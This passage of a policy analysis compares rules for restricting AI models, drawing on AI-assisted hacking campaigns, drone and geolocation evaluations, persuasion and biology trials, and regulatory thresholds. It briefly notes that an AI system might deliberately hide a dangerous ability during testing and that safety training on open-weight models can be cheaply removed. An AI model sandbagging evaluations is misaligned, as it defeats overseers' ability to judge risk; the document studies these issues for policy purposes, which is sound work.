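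Testers could also add an ability instead of removing one, by giving GPT-5.6 Sol an expert's plan for Zero Energy and seeing whether it then finished. If it did, the attack would still require planning, but the model would not have to do it. We don't know whether it would finish, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But real attackers have already divided the work this way.

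### What hackers did with DeepSeek

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described an espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that it calls Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The hackers mostly used a model from DeepSeek. In July, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's main cyber range.

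The attackers ran the model in ARTEX, a freely available scaffold. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives a model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an attack into tasks for several agents. A person chose the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points. The model selected the commands to run, and when one route failed, the agents tried another.

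The attack involved a good deal of planning, but the operator, the scaffold and the model each did part of it, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. The techniques were familiar, and in at least one case the operator gave the agents keys and other data from earlier leaks.

The campaign used a great deal of computing. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy. That many tokens would cost about $17 at the price AISI paid to run DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $1,190 at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model, but the comparison suggests why a cheap model can be more useful to hackers than a more capable one. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that researchers had yet to see an attack with the stronger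 Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Researchers also said that DeepSeek's weak safeguards attracted hackers.

A hacker working by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike's own report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, concludes that this probably lets one operator attack more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

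It is much less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It told CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%. Even nine break-ins in 11 days is a lot for one operation, particularly if the victims include foreign ministries.

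In a smaller campaign, people did a different part of the work. Kaspersky, another security company, found that Chinese-speaking attackers had manually broken into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America and explored the network for about a day. Two weeks later they installed an agent, which took three to four days to gain control of the main administrators' accounts. The program on the victim's machine carried out commands that a model sent from the attackers' own server, and contained no AI itself.

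Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Attackers have had little reason to wait for a model that can plan a whole attack, because they can do the parts it can't. According to TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm cited by NDTV, Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

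Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI capable of serious attacks. Weakening this particular skill may do little against a group that succeeds with familiar techniques, and it doesn't affect models that hackers have already downloaded.

In cyberattacks, something has to run the model's commands, and cheap computing largely determines how many victims a group can reach. The model's own planning matters most when attackers have no expert, and perhaps when they target well-defended networks where a written plan soon fails. Against weaker targets, a model that is mediocre at planning can do serious harm if a person directs it.

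### Drones and photographs

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers tasks that depend on very different abilities. In the drone tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated drone, flew it, studied the recorded flight and revised the software. It had only 12 launches in most of the tests, so it could not keep guessing.

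One test was to hit a vehicle. The table gives the share of launches that succeeded on two of its nine versions, and on all nine together.

| Model | Parked, clearly visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
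| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

Code execution matters a great deal here, because each launch shows the model the errors in its software. Opus 5 also wrote a small simulation of the drone and tested its software there first, which no other model tried. This let it use more computing to get more feedback without using up launches.

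Planning probably mattered too. Revising a plan is useful only if the model keeps the parts that work. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code after each launch, while Mythos Preview changed 25% and rebuilt its software from scratch far more often. Anthropic thinks the smaller edits partly explain why Opus 5 did better.

Anthropic did not vary the number of tokens or withhold the launch results, so these tests don't show that a model needs all three abilities to write such software. The tests took place entirely in simulation and did not measure uplift. A group that wants a working weapon still needs parts, explosives and tests on real hardware, and Anthropic expects materials to remain an important constraint for now. It also says its investigators have found people successfully using models for this kind of work, so some people evidently find the software worth having.

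Finding out where someone took a photograph barely requires any of the three. Anthropic showed models 6,000 social media photographs and asked where each was taken, without search, tools or hidden data in the image file. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres. The top 0.01% of human players of an online game based on the same skill had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the game uses street images and lets players look around. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead over its other models to better vision and knowledge of the world.

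When locating photographs, Opus 5 had a median error of 181 kilometres, much worse than both Mythos models, although it beat them overall in the drone test. Nobody can therefore rank these models by danger on a single scale. A government that restricted only models with all three abilities could allow the open sale of a model that is very good at locating photographs but bad at programming.

Identifying one location rarely harms anyone by itself. The danger comes when a state or a stalker does this with many photographs or many people, which requires computing. In another of Anthropic's tests, models looked for accounts that belonged to the same person in simulated social media posts. A typical set contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic points out that the cost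 of analysts' time, more than secrecy, has protected many people from such surveillance. Running more copies of a model removes that protection, even if no copy can plan for more than a few minutes.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case of a potentially harmful skill that doesn't depend on running code. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

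The AI needed only conversation to do this. Keeping track of an argument takes some planning, but far less than a 15-hour attack on a network. Extra tokens may not help much within a conversation, because a model can't start over with the same person after a bad opening and has no quick, reliable way to check whether it has changed someone's mind.

Extra copies, however, can expand a persuasion campaign. If one copy is worth three canvassers, a thousand copies working at once are worth 3,000. A propagandist would still have to find people willing to talk, whereas the people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. Ordinary software can send the messages and manage the accounts, so even a large campaign wouldn't require the model to write or run programs. The model's skill and the number of copies matter most for persuasion, so a rule that applied only to models with all three abilities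 would come too late.

### Biology

In biology, the best evidence about novices comes from the 153-participant trial that Musheno cited. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. The participants then attempted hands-on tasks that together resembled recovering a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

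This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished in either group that chance could have hidden a real effect. The figures are compatible with models raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The group with models also did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. Today's models can also plan for much longer than those of mid-2025.

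Still, the trial shows that good written advice is not enough to make a novice competent at laboratory work. The person has to handle the materials, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately to the model. Code execution doesn't help with most of these tasks. Retrying is also slow. If each of ten steps takes a week, three tries at every step would take 30 weeks, while an agent can try a computer command three times in under a minute.

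Long-horizon planning is probably the most important ability for this kind of work, because a model that keeps track of months of failed attempts could help a novice work out what to change. Code execution and extra computing matter more for design work on a computer, such as choosing and arranging DNA sequences. They would also matter more for laboratory work if the novice could send instructions to a robotic laboratory. For someone working alone with ordinary equipment, the main limits are still materials and practical skill, and the trial showed no sign that the 2025 models removed them.

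## What rule should decide which models to restrict

Cyberattacks, drone software, persuasion and laboratory work depend on different abilities, so any single rule for restricting models will make mistakes. It can restrict a harmless model, which is a false alarm, or leave a dangerous one on open sale, which is a miss. Five rules are worth comparing:

- The any-ability rule restricts a model that is strong at long-horizon planning, at code execution or at using extra computing.
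- The combination rule restricts a model only if it is strong at all three.
- The skill rule restricts a model that scores high on one dangerous skill, such as writing exploits.
- The end-to-end rule restricts a model that can carry out a whole harmful task in a test.
- The computing rule restricts a model if its training used more than a set amount of computing.

Developers can apply the computing rule earliest, because even before they train a model they know roughly how much computing it will take. The any-ability and combination rules rely on general tests that most developers run anyway. Testing a single skill costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An end-to-end test is much more work, and AISI needed five months to prepare Zero Energy.

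### Thresholds that already exist

Governments and companies have written versions of most of these rules. The table sorts nine thresholds by type.

| Threshold | Type | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main threshold | Computing | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties to assess and reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | Computing | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
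| China's draft export rules, large models | Any one of three measures | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Export licence |
| China's draft export rules, cyber tools | Skill | Generating malicious code, or finding software flaws | Export ban for the first, licence for the second |
| DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 | Skill, relative to rivals | Exceeding the world's best models on certain risks | No deployment until the company has a safety margin |
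| US Executive Order 14409 | Skill or end-to-end (the tests are secret) | A classified level of cyber ability | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | Skill or end-to-end | Exploits for hardened systems, or whole new attacks on them | Stronger safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | List of factors | Size, number of users, autonomy, scalability, tools and others | Same duties as the main threshold |
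| China's draft export rules, agents | Closest to a combination | Planning, tool use, task depth, success rate and others | Export licence |

Several of these thresholds do not restrict access to anything. California's law, for example, uses the amount of computing to decide which developers must publish a framework, a document explaining how they will manage severe risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The number of operations (single calculations) is a reasonable way to choose who has to do paperwork, because it is easy to check and a mistake does little harm.

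The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor basis for deciding who may use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call it a coarse measure whose link to ability changes as training methods improve. They would use a high figure as grounds for putting a model in a stricter class, but would not exempt a model from restrictions because its figure is low.

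The European and Californian thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. By late October 2026, the Chinese models trained with the most computing had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the Californian one.

China's commerce and science ministries published their draft on October 16, 2026. It uses the Californian figure for large models and adds two measures, and a model that meets any of the three needs a licence. One of the added measures is the number of parameters. Many Chinese developers build very large models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one task, so the amount of computing used in training understates their ability. ChinaTalk considers parameters a much better guide to the leading Chinese models, but notes that a developer can choose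 to stay just below 2 trillion parameters.

The other measure is whether a model places in the world's top ten on a public ranking of overall performance, a special skill or usage. Because usage counts, a weak but popular model could qualify.

Neither numerical threshold would have covered the DeepSeek model that Vapor Panda used, because no DeepSeek model had reached 2 trillion parameters and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on rankings might have covered it, but only if the regulator happened to choose a list on which the model ranked high.

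Preventing misuse was probably not the main purpose of these numbers. ChinaTalk groups the controls on large models with those that mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The exemptions support this reading. The commerce ministry says, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that letting foreigners use a licensed model through an app or programming interface does not count as exporting it. Publishing the technology as open source gets an automatic licence, which is the opposite of what preventing misuse requires, because nobody can take back what has been downloaded.

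The parts of the draft that clearly concern misuse are skill rules. The ministry proposes to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and automatically modifies it, and to require a licence for technology that helps to find software flaws. This difference makes sense because defenders need to find flaws but rarely need to produce malicious code. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the draft would also ban exports of agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence. That restriction depends more on where an agent will be used than on how capable it is.

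Some developers reacted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world.

According to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, which relays a Reuters report, DeepSeek now sorts its models into risk levels with increasingly strict safety requirements. If a model exceeds the world's best systems on the risk of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation or loss of control, DeepSeek will hold it back until the company has found a sufficient safety margin.

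A threshold set relative to rival models can allow the release of a model that an absolute threshold would restrict. Suppose the best closed model scores 60% on a test of exploit writing, and its developer offers it only to vetted defenders. A DeepSeek model that scored 59% would not exceed that score, so this part of the policy would not prevent its public release. Since leading open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by some months, the strictest level may rarely apply. Stelling and colleagues, who found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, warned that this practice could let standards weaken across the industry.

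The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets an absolute threshold. A model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The first is a skill rule and the second is an end-to-end rule. Planning, running code and using more computing power all help a model meet the second, but they are not part of the definition because it describes the result.

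### The nearest things to a combination rule

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act comes close to naming the three abilities. It lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to impose the Act's extra duties on a model below the computing threshold. One item covers test results, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. Autonomy roughly corresponds to long-horizon planning, and tools include code execution. The Act does not define "scalability", which could mean doing better with more computing or serving many users at once.

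The annex sets no levels for these abilities and does not require a model to have all of them. It lists them alongside different kinds of factors, such as the number of business users. The Commission could therefore use it to apply either a combination rule or an any-ability rule.

China's draft is more specific about agents. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists the abilities that the draft considers: planning independently, dividing up tasks, coordinating several agents, using tools and operating computer systems. The draft measures these by how deep a task the agent can carry out, how accurate it is and how often it succeeds. An agent needs a licence only if it reaches the specified figures.

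Planning and code execution are on this list, and coordinating several agents is one way to use more computing. The entry works as a combination rule only if an agent must reach every figure, not just one.

Toh and Jain propose the opposite. They would place each system in one of three classes based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The strictest result on any of these would decide the class, and only vetted organisations could use systems in the top class. A developer therefore couldn't get a powerful agent into a lower class by calling it a teaching aid.

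### Five invented models

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can restrict different models. Model A is an office assistant whose developer left attack techniques out of its training. B is a leading general model. C is an agent that often fails but is cheap enough for a user to make many attempts. D is a specialist at finding and exploiting flaws, and E is a large science chatbot.

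A model is "dangerous" here if it would let users carry out serious cyberattacks they otherwise could not. The coding score measures how well a model writes, runs and repairs programs. The computing gain is the improvement, in percentage points, on a set of general tasks when the user gives the model ten times as much computing.

| Model | Time horizon | Coding score | Computing gain | Exploit score | Training operations | Completes a test attack | Dangerous |
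|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 hours | 85% | 12 | 10% | 3 × 10²⁶ | No | No |
| B | 20 hours | 90% | 15 | 60% | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 hours | 82% | 20 | 25% | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1 hour | 70% | 3 | 55% | 1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| E | 2 hours | 50% | 4 | 2% | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

Suppose a regulator counts a time horizon of 10 hours, a coding score of 80%, a computing gain of 10 points and an exploit score of 40% as high, and sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

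| Rule | Restricts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ability | A, B, C | 1 (A) | 1 (D) |
| Combination | A, B | 1 (A) | 2 (C, D) |
| Skill | B, D | 0 | 1 (C) |
| End-to-end | B, C | 0 | 1 (D) |
| Computing | A, B, E | 2 (A, E) | 2 (C, D) |

Five other models could produce a different order, so the reasons for the mistakes matter more than the totals. The combination rule wrongly restricts A because A is good at work in general. It misses C because a three-hour horizon looks harmless, although C's users can make up for the short horizon with many cheap attempts.

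The end-to-end rule misses D because D can't carry out a whole attack, but a group of experienced hackers can take one of its exploits and do the rest themselves. The skill rule catches D but misses C, which writes exploits unreliably and succeeds by trying many times. A regulator who restricted any model that met either rule would get all five right.

In practice, testers are likely to see C complete the attack only if they repeat the test many times. If C succeeds in one run out of 50 and the testers stop after ten, they have an 18% chance of seeing a success.

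The skill and end-to-end rules also cover only the harms that someone thought to test. If E turned out to be very good at persuading people to hand over their savings, neither rule would restrict it, because both tests concern hacking. The computing rule would restrict it, but only by luck. This gap exists in practice, since most companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified in advance. The gap is the best argument for keeping a general rule alongside the specific ones.

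### When every coding assistant qualifies

Model A illustrates a serious objection to the combination rule. Ordinary coding assistants also have all three abilities, so whether a model is restricted depends entirely on the cut-offs, and a ten-hour horizon doesn't correspond to any point at which a model becomes dangerous.

The cut-off would be hard to choose. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold openly, at about 12 hours, and that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, at 16 hours or more. A ten-hour cut-off would have restricted both models. A 14-hour cut-off would have restricted only Mythos Preview, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than METR's margin of error. ExploitGym separated the models much better, with a tenfold difference in their results.

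Describing autonomy in words does not solve this. Toh and Jain use a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it operates. At level 3, a system works for extended periods and has authority to act outside the conversation. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top class even if its other abilities would put it lower. But a coding agent that spends a day rewriting a company's software already fits level 3, so applying the scale strictly could require identity checks for many everyday products.

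The objection is convincing against using the combination to restrict models, but much weaker against using it to decide which models get an end-to-end test. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary test rather than the loss of a whole market.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the test costs $200,000, that releasing a dangerous model causes $100 million in damage, and that restricting a harmless one costs its users $50 million. Let p be the chance that a given model is dangerous. If no test is available, restricting the model makes sense when the expected damage is greater than the expected loss to users:

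p × 100 million > (1 − p) × 50 million

This is true when p is above one third. But if a reliable test is available, paying for it makes sense when

p × 100 million > 200,000

which is true when p is above 0.2%. A regulator can therefore set the cut-offs for testing far lower than anyone would set them for restriction. They only need to be low enough that few dangerous models fall below them.

If the regulator tests any model with a horizon of at least 3 hours, a coding score of at least 60% and a computing gain of at least 5 points, it will test A, B and C of the five invented models. It then restricts B and C, which complete the attack, and allows open sale of A, which does not. This rule still misses D, because D's general abilities are low, but a skill test would find it, and skill tests are cheap enough to run on every model.

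The low cut-offs would include most of the leading models of 2026, so this would save little at the biggest companies. It would save more among smaller developers, whose models are mostly well below the frontier.

### When one ability makes up for another

Model C raises a different problem. Separate cut-offs work only if a weakness in one ability makes a model safe, but an attacker may be able to make up for poor planning by buying more attempts. Suppose two models cost about $85 and $1.19 per run, as Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did in AISI's tests. The expensive one completes an attack in 1 run out of 20, and the cheap one in 1 out of 1,000. With $1,000, an attacker can run the expensive model 11 times, for a 43% chance of success, or the cheap one 840 times, for a 57% chance. The cheap model is therefore more dangerous in this attacker's hands, even though any sensible test of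 planning would rank it far below the expensive one.

Against a defended network, 840 noisy attempts would probably fail, and the better planner would be more useful. So the abilities can substitute for one another mainly where failed attempts have no consequences.

We could loosen the rule to restrict any model that is strong in at least two of the three abilities. In the example, this would restrict C, which has a high coding score and a high computing gain. But the rule would still treat each ability separately, so it would leave a model just below all three cut-offs unrestricted, even if its abilities together made it dangerous.

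A better reply is to measure the result directly. An end-to-end test doesn't need to know whether a model succeeded through good planning or many attempts, provided the testers spend enough. The earlier formula for repeated runs shows how much that is. Suppose the attacker can afford k runs and the testers see N runs in a row fail. For the testers to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success is below q, they need

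N = k × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

If q is one half, N is about 4.3 times k, so the testers have to spend about 4.3 times an attacker's budget to show that the attacker would probably fail. If q is one tenth, they have to spend about 28 times the attacker's budget to show that the attacker would almost certainly fail.

Testing for an attacker with $1,000 takes $4,300 or about $28,000 in model costs, which any large developer can afford. For a state with $1 million, it takes $4.3 million or about $28 million. A cheap model is no harder to test than an expensive one, since its low price helps the testers as much as the attacker. But nobody will pay $28 million to test each new model, which is another reason to choose which models to test by their general abilities.

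### Measuring the strongest models

The combination rule also depends on accurate measurements in the range where they are least accurate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so regulators could not have used it to tell whether the model was above or below a ten-hour cut-off.

This matters less if the cut-off only decides which models get further tests. Even the bottom of that interval is above three hours, so METR could say that the model qualified without knowing its exact horizon. A measurement of "at least 16 hours" is as useful as an exact figure for such a decision.

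Other measures have the same problem as time horizons. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's network-attack tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in every run. A test that a model passes every time can still justify a restriction, but it can't show how strong the safeguards need to be or whether the next model is more dangerous. Under any of the rules, testers will need harder ranges to find that out.

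False reassurance is worse, and Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI system might cause it by deliberately hiding a dangerous ability during a test. They also argue that thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin helps with ordinary measurement error, but not much with a model that performs badly on purpose, because its score could be wrong by any amount. The amount of computing used in training has an advantage here, because the model can't change it. If a model was trained with much more computing than its rivals but scores far below them, testers have a reason to re-examine it.

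Open-weight models need a different kind of margin, because attackers may run a modified version of the model that the developer tested. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. They conclude that testers can learn little about modified copies by evaluating the original, and want them to check whether safeguards still work after deliberate retraining.

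The same check would be useful for the Chinese models whose developers have reduced their offensive cyber abilities. Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Someone who downloads such a model could try to teach it the missing material, so before publishing the weights, a developer could try the same thing with a plausible attacker's budget and then rerun the exploit tests.

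### Who can check a classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes checking especially difficult. It directs US agencies to measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.

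Under a US executive order on AI, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. It adds that the order expressly avoids creating a compulsory licence.

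The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define its central term and gave the agencies until August 1 to do so. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

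The Congressional Research Service also saw three ways dangerous models could escape review. Developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. The public can eventually notice which developers declined, because companies tend to announce that they are cooperating. It can't judge whether the criteria are too narrow without seeing them. But it needs no secret information to see that the order covers only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at helping to make a pathogen but poor at hacking would not qualify.

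Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would interest other governments. But these reasons apply more to the test questions than to the threshold. Irregular, for example, keeps its tasks private but publishes scores and describes what the tasks involve.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres' staff already work in secure facilities, and the centres take no money from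 AI developers, so they would gain nothing from a particular result.

This would make technical errors less likely. It would do less to prevent errors that suit the government, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that a threshold was wrong. The public would still have to trust the report, because it couldn't read it.

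The agencies could make a rough outside check possible by publishing a little more: whether they test single skills or whole attacks, how many tokens and attempts they allow, and which released models they have designated. Researchers could then compare the list of designated models with published results. If the list omitted a model that took over Zero Energy in every run, the NSA would need to explain why.

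A public threshold can be hard to check too. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study measured what companies had written down in 2025, and some may do more than they promise. It also found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe". OpenAI's definition of Critical similarly depends on the word "hardened", and AISI and Irregular seem to have reached different conclusions about what GPT-6 Astra can do to a hardened target.

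Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify which class a model belongs to, using published criteria. They think developers could classify models quickly but without outside verification, while laws would have authority but be slow and coarse. An institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. A law requiring developers to provide that access would strengthen the institute's position.

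A threshold also matters less if a government can restrict models without using it. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the classified tests were due. The government used export controls, which did not depend on the tests. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show the NSA a model early if that could lead to a ban, or might decide that early cooperation is the best way to avoid one.

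The organisations the order is meant to help face a similar uncertainty. A water utility that wants early access to a covered model has to become a trusted partner, but there are no public criteria for becoming one. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A utility that was turned down could then at least find out why.
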